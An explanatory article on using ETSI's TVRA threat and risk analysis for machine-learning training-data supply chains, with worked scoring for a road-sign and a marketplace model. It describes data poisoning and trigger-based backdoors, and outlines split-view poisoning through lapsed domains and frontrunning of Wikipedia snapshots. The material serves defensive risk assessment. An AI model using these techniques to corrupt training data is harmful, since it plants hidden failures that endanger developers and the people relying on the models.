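# Threat and risk analysis methods for machine-learning data supply chains

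## Training data, its supply chain and the purpose of a risk analysis

A machine-learning model is a computer program that takes its behaviour from examples, called training data, instead of from rules written by a programmer. Organisations often get photographs, text, sensor readings and labels from outside, through websites, contractors, data vendors and cloud stores. The data supply chain is all the sources, people, organisations and systems through which data passes before and while a model trains on it. Anyone who can change the data along the way has some influence over how the finished model behaves. Data poisoning means adding or changing training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants.

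Threat and risk analysis covers procedures for working out where a system is open to attack and which defences are worth their cost. One of them is Threat, Vulnerability and Risk Analysis (TVRA), which the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) specifies in *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and protocols; Part 1* (2025). TVRA grew out of ETSI's work on telephone and internet networks, so analysts who apply it to a training set may miss threats or rate them poorly. A training set differs in several ways from the equipment and records that security analysts usually examine.

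### The life of one dataset

Suppose a carmaker wants a model that recognises road signs in photographs. The stages in this example follow the data life cycle in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (2021).

The carmaker first has to acquire pictures. Some come from a public photo site, where volunteers can post anything. Some come from cameras on its own test cars, and somebody with a sticker can change what those cameras record without touching a computer. Others come from a university group that has already published a labelled collection and decides which pictures and labels it contains. Part of the data may also be synthetic, meaning that another model generated it, in which case the people who trained that model belong to the supply chain too.

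During curation, the next stage, engineers merge the three sources, remove duplicates and blurred shots, convert the files to one format and add altered copies (darker, tilted) to enlarge the set. A contractor's annotators then label each picture, for example as "stop" or "speed limit 50". All these people need to open and alter the raw data, so ETSI regards processing as the greatest opportunity for harmful changes, whether malicious or accidental. Outsourcing increases this risk, particularly where one contractor handles data for several companies.

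In the meantime, the pictures are stored, often with a cloud provider. The carmaker's administrators can alter them there, and so can an intruder who has stolen an administrator's password. According to ETSI, moving to the cloud means that the customer can see less of how the store works and the data crosses more networks, but the largest providers usually offer better security than a company could expect from a store it built itself.

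Data can change each time it passes from one party to another. The usual check is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which comes out differently if the file has changed. If an engineer hashes the whole collection on the day it is gathered, later recipients can hash their own copies and compare the results. A match rules out tampering since the first hash but gives no information about what happened before it. *AI Data Security* (2025) therefore gives users of third-party data two separate duties: to make sure that the data is sound when it comes in, and to make sure that nobody can compromise it afterwards. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote the document with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

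In training, the learning algorithm runs over the pictures repeatedly. After each round it adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the error rate is acceptable. The engineers choose which pictures go in and in what order. They also hold back a portion of the data for testing, which needs as much protection as the rest. If an attacker changed labels before the data was split, some of the wrong labels may well be in the test portion too, and the engineers will then be testing the model against them.

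Once the model is running in cars, the carmaker monitors how it performs, collects new pictures from the road and retrains the model on them. The supply chain then includes every driver and anybody who can put an object in front of a camera. The NSA says this new data should meet the same security standards as the original data and be verified each time it is used to retrain the model.

Real supply chains vary more than this one. ETSI cites research on organisations in the United Kingdom, which found that they used data from both internal and external sources. They commonly stored it in the cloud, though on-premises storage was not rare. They mostly processed it in-house, but some passed it to third parties or even to customers. Many started from a model that someone else had already trained, which adds a second supply chain for that model's training data.

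### Why training data differs from other stored data

Models learn their decision logic from data, so a person who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic, according to the NSA. In this respect, a training set is more like source code than a set of records. When an intruder changes an address in a customer database, a parcel goes astray, and a clerk can find the fault by looking at the record. If the intruder instead changes the labels on some stop-sign pictures in the road-sign collection, the harm occurs in a car, at a junction that appears in none of the pictures.

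Training data is harder to check than source code, however. A reviewer can read code line by line and find the harmful instruction, but no single photograph contains an instruction to misread a sign. That behaviour results from training on many examples together. Testing the finished program is also less conclusive than it often is for conventional software. ETSI observes in the TVRA specification that testers cannot count on a single, testable expected output from a machine-learning system for a given input, so small variations in output could hide a deliberate alteration. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) attributes the difficulty of detecting poisoned data to the size of typical training sets and their many scattered sources.

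Security engineers have traditionally protected sensitive systems by restricting access to them. But a machine-learning project needs a continuing supply of large amounts of representative data, and because this data is expensive to gather and label, developers increasingly use datasets from outside their own organisation. The carmaker can therefore end up training on photographs supplied by outsiders even if none of them can access its servers.

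Developers reuse both datasets and models, so one compromised dataset can keep corrupting new models for a long time, even when a later model does a different job from the earlier one. ETSI gives the example of a language model that prepares text for an email filter. If an attacker has compromised the language model, malicious messages can get past the filter even though nobody has tampered with the filter itself.

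Attackers can reach training data by ordinary routes such as phishing, stolen accounts and badly secured storage, and good conventional security practice makes these less likely to work. A conventional analysis should identify the risk of a stolen password. The risk that a volunteer will contribute a doctored photograph is harder to identify, because the volunteer doesn't need a password.

### Ways and aims of manipulation

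An attacker can corrupt a dataset in several ways, which require different degrees of access. Label modification changes the labels but not the samples, for instance by marking images of stop signs as speed limits. It applies to supervised learning, which relies on labelled examples, and a dishonest annotator is well placed to do it. Data injection adds new samples, either to teach the model something false or to dilute the useful data with noise. It requires no access to the existing data, so acquisition is the stage most exposed to it. Data modification alters samples already in the set. It requires full access to the training data, and the exposed stage is the later one, when staff clean and enrich the data. Reordering changes only the sequence in which samples reach the model during training, so checking each file against its hash would not detect it. ETSI, citing what was then very recent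 research, reports that reordering can also degrade performance.

TVRA's catalogue includes threats closely related to all of these. Under manipulation, ETSI lists the unauthorised deletion, insertion, modification, reordering, replay or delay of data. The word "unauthorised" is awkward because a volunteer who posts a doctored picture on a public site breaks none of the carmaker's access rules. ETSI deals with this by giving data poisoning "at source" its own entry beside the older one, so an analyst who works through the whole catalogue will at least come across it.

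Attackers also differ in their aims. Some want to make the model worse in general, perhaps until it is useless. Others want it to fail only in cases they choose and to work normally otherwise. A backdoor is a targeted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, the road-sign model might read every ordinary stop sign correctly but read any stop sign with a small yellow square on it as a speed limit. If the test pictures contain no yellow squares, the tests will not reveal the backdoor. As ETSI stresses in the *Problem Statement*, a backdoor attacker acts twice, first planting the pattern during training and later presenting the trigger to the running model, whereas plain poisoning is finished once training is over. Poisoned data is one way to plant a backdoor, but a model can also inherit one from the pre-trained model on which its developers built it.

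Security engineers sort harms by the property the victim loses. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can access the information. Integrity means that information and the methods that process it are accurate and complete. Availability means that authorised users can reach and use a thing when they need it. Changed labels are a loss of integrity. Severe general degradation is also a loss of availability, because a sign reader that is wrong most of the time is unusable.

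ETSI has matched these properties to the stages of the machine-learning life cycle, counting only problems specific to machine learning. It lists integrity issues for acquisition and curation, all three kinds of issue for training and deployment, and integrity and availability issues for later upgrades. For testing, it lists only availability issues. This seems inconsistent with ETSI's earlier warning that the held-back test data matters as much as the training data, and an analyst who relied on the matching alone could overlook a poisoned test set.

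The relevant threats to the data supply chain are threats of manipulation. ETSI excludes data theft from its 2021 report as a traditional cybersecurity problem, and keeps this exclusion in a later report with the same title. Theft can still matter as a step towards manipulation, since an attacker may steal a model, or build an approximation of it, to prepare a poisoning attack.

### Assets, threats and risk

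In risk analysis, an asset is anything in the system worth protecting. ETSI recognises physical assets, such as servers; human assets, such as annotators; and logical assets, meaning the information that the equipment stores and handles. The road-sign dataset and its label file are logical assets.

A weakness is a property of an asset that somebody could attack. For example, the contractor's software might let any annotator overwrite any label and keep no log of who did so. A threat is something that could cause harm through such a weakness, such as the secret relabelling of stop signs. The threat agent is whoever or whatever carries it out, such as a bribed annotator, an intruder or a malicious program. A weakness becomes a vulnerability only when a viable threat exists for it. If only one trusted person used the same software, on a locked machine, the weakness would remain, but the analyst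 might reasonably conclude that nobody was in a position to exploit it.

Risk measures how much a vulnerability matters. TVRA calculates it as the likelihood of an attack multiplied by its impact, so an easy attack that does little harm can rank below a difficult one that causes crashes. A countermeasure is something the organisation adds or changes to reduce the likelihood or the impact. For example, the contractor could keep a log and require a second annotator to confirm every label. The risk that remains is called the residual risk, such as the chance that two annotators collude or that nobody reads the log. Countermeasures can also become assets with their own weaknesses. The log needs protection from the people whose work it records, and ETSI warns that an organisation can add so many protective measures that the system becomes too complicated to protect.

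An experienced engineer could name several dangers to the carmaker's project from memory, but is more likely to remember attacks that somebody noticed. In 2021 ETSI knew of few reported attacks on AI data supply chains, but cautioned that this was not evidence that such attacks were absent, since a competent attacker with a narrow target is hard to detect. TVRA starts from the assumption that every asset has weaknesses, and the analyst has to check that assumption for each asset, including the mundane ones that nobody worries about.

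A common procedure also lets an organisation compare different dangers on one scale. Without it, an engineer who fears hackers and a manager who distrusts the contractor have no shared way to decide which problem to spend money on. The procedure also leaves a written record of why the organisation chose each countermeasure, which others can later dispute. ETSI asserts that nobody can select countermeasures properly without understanding the system and its threats and systematically comparing costs and benefits. This is a premise of the method, and ETSI does not try to prove it in the specification. A fixed procedure could also lead its users to systematically overlook anything its categories leave out.

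The analyst also has to keep the record current. After any change in the system or its surroundings, such as a new countermeasure or a newly published attack, the analyst must review the conclusions and sometimes start again. A telephone exchange might need this only occasionally, but a road-sign model that retrains on street pictures changes every month. On a strict reading of the rule, the analyst would have to review the conclusions after each retraining.

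## How the TVRA method gets from assets to countermeasures

In TVRA, an analyst starts with a description of a system, assigns a number to each risk, and ends with a list of countermeasures. The current version is ETSI's TS 102 165-1 version 5.3.1, *Method and pro forma for Threat, Vulnerability, Risk Analysis (TVRA)* (2025). The method is meant mainly for systems still being designed. An analyst can also apply it to a system already in use, but by then it may be impossible to redesign the part that causes a risk. The carmaker in the road-sign example reaches that point once it has labelled its photographs and trained on them.

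An older edition (ETSI, 2011) set out the method in ten numbered steps. In 2022 ETSI clarified that the steps are not sequential, and the current edition has no step numbers. The old order still makes sense for a first pass, because most steps use the results of earlier ones. An analyst repeats the analysis as the design develops, starting with a coarse analysis when only the objectives exist, then another when there are requirements, and finally a detailed one on the design itself.

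### Scope, objectives and requirements

The analyst first draws a boundary between the system and its environment, describes the interfaces that cross it, and justifies anything left out. There are no strict rules for placing the boundary, but ETSI suggests that in communication systems it will probably run through interfaces and leave human users in the environment. That is sensible for a telephone network, but in the road-sign project it would put the volunteers who post photographs, and whatever they do to the pictures, outside the system.

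ETSI guards against boundaries drawn for convenience by requiring an analyst who narrows the scope to show that this does not harm the wider environment and that somebody has done a reasonable risk analysis there. The description must also list stakeholders' roles as assets on the boundary. These requirements give an analyst good grounds for including the volunteers, though one in a hurry could still cite the guide to justify leaving them out.

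The next step is to define the objectives, which state broadly what security should achieve. Each one relates to confidentiality, integrity or availability (ETSI groups authenticity and accountability under availability). Objectives must not contain the words "shall" or "should", because those words are reserved for requirements, which specify in detail how to meet an objective. In ETSI's example, the objective is to ensure that only registered users can access the system, and the matching requirement is that a user must log in with a username and password before doing anything else.

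Requirements should also be testable. "The labels shall be correct" would be a poor requirement for the carmaker, since nobody can test it without labelling everything again. "The label store shall accept a label only after two annotators have entered it independently" is much better, although it guarantees less, because two annotators can agree on a wrong label. Requirements for the environment are optional, so an analyst who has put the photo site outside the boundary may end up with no requirement about it.

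### Assets, weaknesses and attack methods

For the inventory of assets, ETSI refers analysts to two general security controls, which deal with hardware and software. An analyst who followed only these controls would list the servers and the labelling program but not the photographs, which the analyst has to add separately as logical assets.

Each entry records the systems where the asset resides and its parents, children and siblings. These relationships are useful for datasets. For example, the university's published collection resides in the systems of everyone who has downloaded it, and the carmaker's merged set is the parent of its training and test portions. The analyst also considers how long the asset will be in use, since an attack that takes longer than that is pointless. If the whole system is too large to understand, the analyst may divide it into several systems and document the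 interfaces between them, which suits a supply chain with many owners.

For each asset, the analyst then looks for weaknesses, threats that could exploit them, and interfaces through which an attack could come. An attack interface can be procedural, such as the contractor's habit of never rechecking a finished batch of labels.

TVRA's list of threats helps with this search in much the same way as STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types. ETSI also matches each threat to the kinds of objective it endangers. Loss or corruption of information endangers integrity and availability. Unauthorised access, masquerade, forgery and repudiation endanger accountability as well. An analyst who classifies a bribed annotator's label changes only as corruption of information may therefore forget to ask whether anyone could later find out who made them.

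### Scoring the difficulty of an attack

The analyst scores each attack on five factors and adds up the points. The sum is the attack potential, and a higher sum means a harder attack. The factors come from the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | a day or less: 0; up to a week: 1; up to two weeks: 2; up to a month: 4; up to two months: 7; up to three: 10; up to four: 13; up to five: 15; up to six: 17; longer: 19 |
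| Expertise | layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the asset | public: 0; restricted: 3; sensitive: 7; critical: 11 |
| Opportunity | unnecessary or unlimited access: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10; none: 999 |
| Equipment | standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |

Time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access, or on how many samples of the asset the attack uses up. "Easy" means less than a day of access or fewer than ten samples, "moderate" less than a month or fewer than fifty, and "difficult" at least a month or fewer than a hundred. "None" means the window is too short for the attack to succeed, as when a key changes every week and the attack takes two weeks. This rating scores 999 points, which puts the attack out of the attacker's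 reach whatever the other scores are.

The sum falls into one of five bands:

- 0 to 9: basic
- 10 to 13: enhanced-basic
- 14 to 19: moderate
- 20 to 24: high
- above 24: beyond high

Only a strong attacker can exploit a vulnerability rated "high", so it is less worrying than one rated "basic".

Suppose somebody bribes one of the contractor's annotators to relabel stop signs as speed limits. The analyst might judge that the attack needs a week (1 point), no special expertise (0), restricted knowledge of the labelling rules (3), less than a day of access (1) and an ordinary computer (0). The sum is 5, which falls in the basic band. Other analysts might choose slightly different values, but the total would have to rise by five points to leave the band.

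Two of ETSI's instructions affect poisoning in particular. First, the analyst must consider what happens if the vulnerability becomes publicly known, because later attackers could then skip the work of discovering it. Once researchers have published a method for poisoning a certain kind of model, the points for time and expertise should fall. Second, if attackers use machine learning themselves, the analyst should rate their equipment as bespoke, even if the software runs on a standard machine, because they have to develop training data and apply it to the target. This adds 7 points. If the person behind the bribe first trained a substitute model to choose the most damaging labels, the sum would rise from 5 to 12, and the attack would count as enhanced-basic. The rule seems to overstate the difficulty of the attack where an attacker can download a suitable model and dataset for free.

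### From threat agents to likelihood

The difficulty of an attack is only half of its likelihood. The analyst also rates the people who might attempt it, on two scales of five levels. Motivation runs from very low, where the attacker sees little or no value in the system, to very high, where attacking the system is the attacker's main aim. Capability runs from very little to formidable, and its five levels correspond to the five bands of attack potential. The two ratings together give the threat level:

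| Capability | Very low motivation (indifferent) | Low (curious) | Medium (interested) | High (committed) | Very high (focused) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Low | Low |
| Little | Negligible | Negligible | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Limited | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Severe |
| Significant | Low | Low | Severe | Severe | Critical |
| Formidable | Low | Moderate | Severe | Critical | Critical |

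ETSI says it may help to distinguish the threat source, who wants the attack and benefits from it, from the threat actor, who carries it out. The bribed annotator is an actor, and the source might be a rival firm. This changes the ratings here because the annotator has very little capability but the firm may have plenty. ETSI otherwise treats source and agent as the same, and the table has no rule for combining one party's motivation with another's capability.

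Motivation is also hard to establish, and ETSI acknowledges that there is no probabilistic way to determine its role in an attack. A fully automated attack can count as very highly motivated by default because the software's only function is to attack.

The threat level and the difficulty band then determine the likelihood. ETSI names five degrees of likelihood but assigns them only three values, which the table shows in brackets.

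| Difficulty band | Negligible threat | Low | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Possible (2) | Likely (3) | Very likely (3) | Very likely (3) | Very likely (3) |
| Enhanced-basic | Unlikely (1) | Possible (2) | Likely (3) | Very likely (3) | Very likely (3) |
| Moderate | Very unlikely (1) | Unlikely (1) | Possible (2) | Likely (3) | Very likely (3) |
| High | Very unlikely (1) | Very unlikely (1) | Unlikely (1) | Possible (2) | Likely (3) |
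| Beyond high | Very unlikely (1) | Very unlikely (1) | Very unlikely (1) | Unlikely (1) | Possible (2) |

In this table, the likelihood depends on how the attacker's strength compares with the strength the attack requires. If we number the difficulty bands *d* from 0 (basic) to 4 (beyond high) and the threat levels *t* from 0 (negligible) to 4 (critical), the likelihood is 1 when *t* is less than *d*, 2 when they are equal and 3 when *t* is greater.

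Negligible is the lowest threat level, so an attack in the basic band scores at least 2, however little capability or motivation the attacker has. An annotator with medium motivation and very little capability is a negligible threat, so the relabelling attack scores 2. If the annotator's motivation is high instead, the attack scores 3.

### From likelihood to risk

Impact also has three values. It is 1 if the damage is low, 2 if the threat affects the interests of providers or subscribers and is too serious to neglect, and 3 if it threatens a basis of the business. "Provider" and "subscriber" are telecommunications terms that don't cover a pedestrian at a junction, but ETSI also defines impact more broadly as harm to the asset or its stakeholders, so an analyst can count the pedestrian as a stakeholder. The analyst would probably give the road-sign labels a 3 in any case, because a series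 of crashes would threaten the carmaker's business.

The analyst may have to adjust the impact for the intensity of the attack. A single attack adds nothing, a moderate number of repeated attacks adds 1 and a heavy number adds 2, but the adjusted impact cannot exceed 3. ETSI had in mind floods of messages from many computers at once, and treats repeated attacks as separate if the asset has time to recover between them. A training set does not recover by itself, so fifty doctored photographs that arrive over a year are all still there at the end. It would be reasonable to treat them as one attack of higher intensity. An analyst who looked only at the long gaps between them would score them as fifty single attacks and add nothing to the impact.

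Risk is likelihood multiplied by impact:

| | Impact 1 | Impact 2 | Impact 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood 1 | 1, minor | 2, minor | 3, major |
| Likelihood 2 | 2, minor | 4, major | 6, critical |
| Likelihood 3 | 3, major | 6, critical | 9, critical |

Countermeasures are not a priority for minor risks. Major risks need serious treatment, and critical risks have the highest priority. The relabelling attack scores 2 × 3 = 6 with the less motivated annotator and 3 × 3 = 9 with the more motivated one, so it is critical in both cases.

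The risk scale is coarse at both ends. Any attack in the basic band is critical if the impact is 3, whatever the attacker's motivation and capability. An asset with an impact of 3 can never have a minor risk, because the likelihood cannot go below 1. This does not fit ETSI's own description of the classes, in which a risk is minor if "the attack is unlikely". An unlikely attack on the road-sign labels scores 3, which is major. Risk researchers have also criticised the practice of multiplying ranks like these.

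### The rule that overrides the score

ETSI warns that the points can badly underrate dangers that develop slowly. An attack that needs years of preparation collects 19 points for time alone, and an analyst may conclude that nobody need worry about it. The specification therefore includes a separate test based on four lengths of time:

- X is how long the asset has to remain secure.
- Y is how long it will take to replace the present protection with something that withstands the new attack.
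- T is how long it will take to develop trust in the replacement.
- Z is how long it will take to break the present protection.

If X + Y + T > Z, the risk is critical, whatever the points indicate.

The rule comes from ETSI's work on quantum computers. Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful time. A sufficiently large quantum computer could solve them using Shor's algorithm, but none exists yet. On the ordinary scale, building one might score 19 for time, 8 for multiple experts and 9 for multiple bespoke equipment. The total of 36 is far into the beyond-high band, even if knowledge and access score 0. Against a severe threat, the likelihood would be 1, so the risk could not exceed 3.

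Suppose a hospital has to keep its patients' records secret for 30 years, needs 8 years to replace its encryption and 2 more to trust the new system, and expects a suitable quantum computer in 20 years. The first three periods total 40 years, which is more than 20, so the records are already at critical risk. An intruder can copy the encrypted records today and read them once the quantum computer is available. These figures are invented, but ETSI also uses health records as its example of data that needs protection for decades.

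ETSI's instructions for applying the rule are not entirely consistent. In one place, ETSI requires the analyst to classify the risk as critical. Elsewhere, it says the analyst should score the time factor as if the attack were viable from the first day, or treat the likelihood as "likely" (3). For an asset with an impact of 1, a likelihood of 3 gives a risk of 3, which is major rather than critical. The requirement to classify the risk as critical has the stronger wording, so it presumably takes precedence.

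The rule is harder to interpret for training data. ETSI introduces it as applying "in all cases". If the road-sign data has to stay sound for the five years the cars are in use, and a bribed annotator can corrupt it in a week, X alone is much greater than Z. The same holds for nearly any practical attack on a long-lived dataset. An analyst who applied the rule literally would rate almost every risk to the data as critical, and the ranking would no longer help anyone decide what to fix first.

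The rule is more plausibly read in a narrower sense, as covering attacks that are not yet practical but may become so while the asset is still in use, because the examples around it concern replacing cryptography and how long health records or network signalling data need protection. It would then apply directly to a digital signature on a dataset, since common signature schemes depend on mathematical problems that Shor's algorithm can solve. It could also apply to a poisoning technique that works only in a laboratory today, if the carmaker expects to train on the same photographs for the next ten years.

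### Choosing countermeasures and going round again

The analyst deals with the critical risks first. The analyst can redesign the asset to remove the weakness, or harden it, which leaves the weakness in place but makes it harder to reach. The carmaker could redesign its labelling by moving the work in-house, or harden it by having a second annotator confirm each label. An analyst may also recommend deterrents outside the system, such as criminal penalties, but these work best on attackers who are merely curious.

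Duplicating an asset generally does not defend it against attack. ETSI points out that a copy has the same vulnerabilities as the original and mainly protects against other failures, such as a power cut at one site. A backup of a poisoned dataset is also poisoned unless it predates the attack.

For each countermeasure, the analyst writes down the threat, the property at stake and the measure. ETSI's example is interception, confidentiality and encryption; for the road signs, it could be manipulation, integrity and a second annotator. The analyst then adds the countermeasure to the inventory as a new asset and repeats the analysis. With a second annotator chosen at random for every picture, the briber might need two months (7 points) and more than a month of access (10 points) to find colluding pairs. With 3 points for knowledge, the sum is 20, in the high band, which lowers the likelihood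 to 1 and the risk from 6 to 3.

The risk cannot go any lower unless the impact falls too. ETSI is inconsistent about whether this can happen. In one passage, it describes impact as "mostly immutable" unless the design or purpose of the system changes, so security design can really affect only the likelihood. In another, it says countermeasures can reduce either one. The carmaker could reduce the harm from a poisoned model by having the car check each sign against a map, but this would change the design of the car and would not protect the dataset.

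If several countermeasures protect the same asset, the analyst uses the lowest impact and, for each likelihood parameter, the value that makes an attack least likely, so measures that make different things harder for the attacker all count. A third annotator would add little to the score if the second had already made the opportunity "difficult", because that is the highest useful rating for the factor. The score may therefore understate the value of layering similar defences.

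A cost-benefit analysis then compares the alternative countermeasures. The costs are the effects on standards design, implementation and operation, each scored 0 for no impact, 1 for low, 4 for medium and 9 for major. The effects on regulatory compliance and market acceptance can be good or bad, so they score −9, −4, 0, 4 or 9. The analysis measures the benefit by comparing the number of minor, major and critical risks before and after applying the countermeasures.

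ETSI works through one example, a countermeasure that reduces the frequency of repeated messages. It has a low impact on standards design and no other costs or side benefits. Before it there are three critical risks, and afterwards there are three major ones. The printed result is 14, but the specification does not print the formula, which is in an accompanying spreadsheet. The result fits if each critical risk weighs 9 and each major risk 4:

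(3 × 9) − (3 × 4) − 1 = 27 − 12 − 1 = 14

The weights of 9 and 4 are inferred. They are a natural choice because they are the highest risk values in the two classes, but any two weights that differ by 5 would give the same answer, and the example contains no minor risks to infer the third weight from. A second version of the example adds a low impact on implementation, which should lower the result to 13, but it still shows 14. That version illustrates how to pick values from a drop-down list, so the picture may have been captured before the spreadsheet updated.

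Under the inferred weights, reducing one critical risk to a major one adds 5 points. If using a second annotator achieves this but has a medium impact on the carmaker's operations, the result is 5 − 4 = 1, which narrowly favours the countermeasure. The total can also favour a countermeasure with a major cost, which ETSI defines as unacceptable, because that cost subtracts only 9 points while reducing two critical risks to major ones adds 10. An analyst should therefore check the individual entries as well as the total.

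The categories also suit writing standards better than running a data project. None covers the accuracy a model may lose when engineers discard suspicious but genuine photographs, so the analyst would have to put this loss under operation, where it is easy to overlook. The law may also require a countermeasure before any calculation is made. For example, personal data may need encryption to comply with European data protection rules even if the analyst finds no viable attack.

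Finally, the analyst turns the chosen countermeasures into detailed requirements and records the whole analysis on a standard form. The cycle ends when no further countermeasure is available or when the organisation accepts the remaining risk. ETSI advises care when publishing the result, because a list of a system's weaknesses is useful to attackers.

Other methods divide the work differently. ISO/IEC 27005, an international standard on managing information security risk, covers the wider cycle of setting criteria, treating risks and communicating about them, and lets organisations choose their own scales. An analyst using it can start from assets, as in TVRA, or from events and their consequences. NIST SP 800-30, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes human error, equipment failure and natural disasters among its sources of threat, whereas TVRA scores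 only attacks. This matters for training data because an honest annotator who misunderstands the instructions can do as much damage as a bribed one. The guide also separates the likelihood of an attempted attack from the likelihood that the attempt causes harm. An attack tree is a diagram rather than a full procedure, with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways to reach it on the branches below. Branches are joined by "and" if the attacker needs all of them and by "or" if any one will do. A tree can show that an intruder must first steal a password and then change the labels, and an analyst could draw one when working out attack methods in a TVRA.

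### What ETSI adds for AI systems

The TVRA specification has two non-binding annexes on AI. Annex K, on analysing AI systems, is a single short paragraph. The analyst decomposes an AI system "in like manner to any other system" and applies the ordinary method. It adds only that a running AI system may modify its own behaviour, so the analyst should assess how likely the system is to change and how that would affect the risk. There are no special points, scales or tables for datasets.

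Although Annex J is about the use of AI in the analysis and in attacks, it contains more of the useful material than Annex K, which leaves out the following points. ETSI describes datasets as significant assets that relate to the other components differently from ordinary assets. It also counts labels as assets, because an attacker can use them to learn what the data means. It sorts attacks on AI by whether they make a model do, learn or reveal the wrong thing. Manipulating the input to a finished model makes it do the wrong thing, and poisoning makes it learn the wrong thing. Both count as manipulation in TVRA's list of threats.

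A separate document, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology* (2022), defines AI threat concepts and the relationships between them. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025) updates and extends it. Both classify data poisoning as a form of information corruption and incomplete data as a form of information loss.

The classification gives poisoning a place in the method, but it may lead readers to assume that poisoned data looks like other corrupted data. A corrupted file often fails to open or no longer matches its hash, whereas a photograph poisoned at source can open normally and match its hash. In the later edition, ETSI (2025) added notes that poisoning is complex to identify clearly, often leads a model to an answer in the attacker's favour, and may introduce bias into data that had none. Both editions also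 state that composite attacks, such as impersonating an authorised person to corrupt data, are hard to represent in a simple threat tree.

The ontology is more helpful for identifying possible attackers. ETSI lists training data providers, such as a labelling service, as a separate class of actor from data owners, model providers, consumers and outsiders. Outsiders include anyone who can influence the system's inputs at any stage, even through incidental access. An analyst who used this list to draw the boundary would probably include the volunteers on the photo site.

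The treatment of impact is more doubtful. ETSI argued in 2022 that if a system's purpose is the same with or without AI, the impact of its failure must also be the same, so AI should add nothing to the impact score. If adding AI changes the purpose, the impact will very likely change too. The 2025 edition omits the risk assessment chapter that contained both this argument and a set of business questions, including how far down the supply chain the impact of AI extends. It keeps only a general statement, in a passage about attackers who use AI as a tool, that an attack's impact is fixed while its likelihood changes over time.

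The 2022 argument is sound but incomplete. A car that misreads a stop sign is equally dangerous whether the fault is in a rule that a programmer wrote or in a model trained on photographs. But the harm from an attack also depends on how long the fault lasts and how hard it is to repair, and the two systems can differ greatly in both. ETSI itself regards being able to reverse an attack as a key aspect of integrity, and says that the effect of malicious data is extremely difficult to undo without significant retraining, which takes large amounts of reliable data and computing power. The effect can also persist in models built on the poisoned one, because further training on local data does not necessarily remove it.

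This doesn't change the score for the road-sign model, because the impact is already 3. It could matter for a company that replaces a hand-written email filter with a learned one. The filter's purpose is unchanged, so an analyst who followed the 2022 argument would keep the old impact. If that impact were 1, a single attack could never score above 3. But an engineer can delete a bad rule from the old filter in minutes, while the learned filter may need new data and retraining. If the analyst raised the impact to 2 for that reason, a likely poisoning attack would score 6 and move from major to critical.

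## A worked risk analysis of a web-collected training set

Suppose an online marketplace wants a model that uses sellers' photographs to file each listing under a category, such as candles, and to block banned goods, such as fireworks. The marketplace trains the model on a free public dataset of captioned pictures. The ratings that follow are illustrative, and another analyst could defend different ones.

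The dataset's maintainers publish a list of a million lines, each with the web address of a picture and a caption, and users download the pictures themselves. Many real datasets take this form because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, as Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) explain in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*.

### Before and after the snapshot

Two parties visit the addresses at different times. On 1 January the maintainers' program takes the snapshot by opening each page, copying a caption from the text around the picture, and adding the address and caption to the list. On 1 December the marketplace's program goes to the same addresses, downloads whatever is there and saves it in a cloud store. The marketplace then trains its model, and repeats the process every December.

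Let *s* be the time of the snapshot, *d* the time of the download and *a* the time when an attacker changes a picture:

- If *a* is earlier than *s*, the maintainers captioned the attacker's picture.
- If *a* falls between *s* and *d*, the maintainers captioned a genuine picture and the marketplace downloads a different one.

An attacker can sometimes change a picture after the snapshot just by buying a domain name. Domain names are leased for short terms, and when the holder stops paying, anyone can take the name over. The new owner controls what appears at every listed address on that domain, and doesn't need to know when anybody will download it. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. The owner can't alter the captions, which are already in the list, but can choose domains whose captions are useful. For example, a fireworks dealer who wants to get past the marketplace's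 ban could buy lapsed domains that used to host pictures of candles, and put pictures of fireworks at the same addresses.

Before the snapshot, the dealer could upload pictures of fireworks to an open photo site, captioned as candles, for the maintainers' program to find. The dealer would then control both the pictures and the captions. The pictures have to stay up until December, so the attack works only if nobody at the photo site notices the false captions and removes them.

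If a curator distributes finished copies instead of addresses, the planted material can be online for much less time. If moderators take a time Δ to notice a bad edit, any edit made between *s* − Δ and the snapshot at *s* ends up in the copy, and stays there even if a moderator reverses it a minute later. Carlini and colleagues describe this attack on Wikipedia and call it frontrunning. Wikipedia's volunteers undo vandalism within a few minutes on average, so an edit at a random time would probably miss the snapshot. But the official snapshot goes through the articles in a documented order, so an attacker can predict to the minute when it will reach a particular article.

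### Scores for three attacks

The marketplace's analyst lists the assets: the addresses, the captions, the pictures on their host sites, the stored copy and the download program, which often comes from a third party. The analyst then considers the lapsed domain, the planted picture and a more conventional attack, in which the dealer tricks an employee into revealing a password and uses it to overwrite pictures in the cloud store.

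The threat level is moderate throughout, which fits a dealer with limited capability and medium motivation. The impact is 2 because banned fireworks on the site would harm the marketplace and its customers but not threaten the basis of the business.

| | Stolen password | Lapsed domain | Planted picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | up to a month: 4 | up to a month: 4 | up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | proficient: 3 | proficient: 3 | proficient: 3 |
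| Knowledge | restricted: 3 | public: 0 | public: 0 |
| Opportunity | moderate: 4 | easy: 1 | easy: 1 |
| Equipment | standard: 0 | standard: 0 | standard: 0 |
| Attack potential | 14, moderate | 8, basic | 8, basic |
| Likelihood | possible (2) | very likely (3) | very likely (3) |
| Risk | 2 × 2 = 4, major | 3 × 2 = 6, critical | 3 × 2 = 6, critical |

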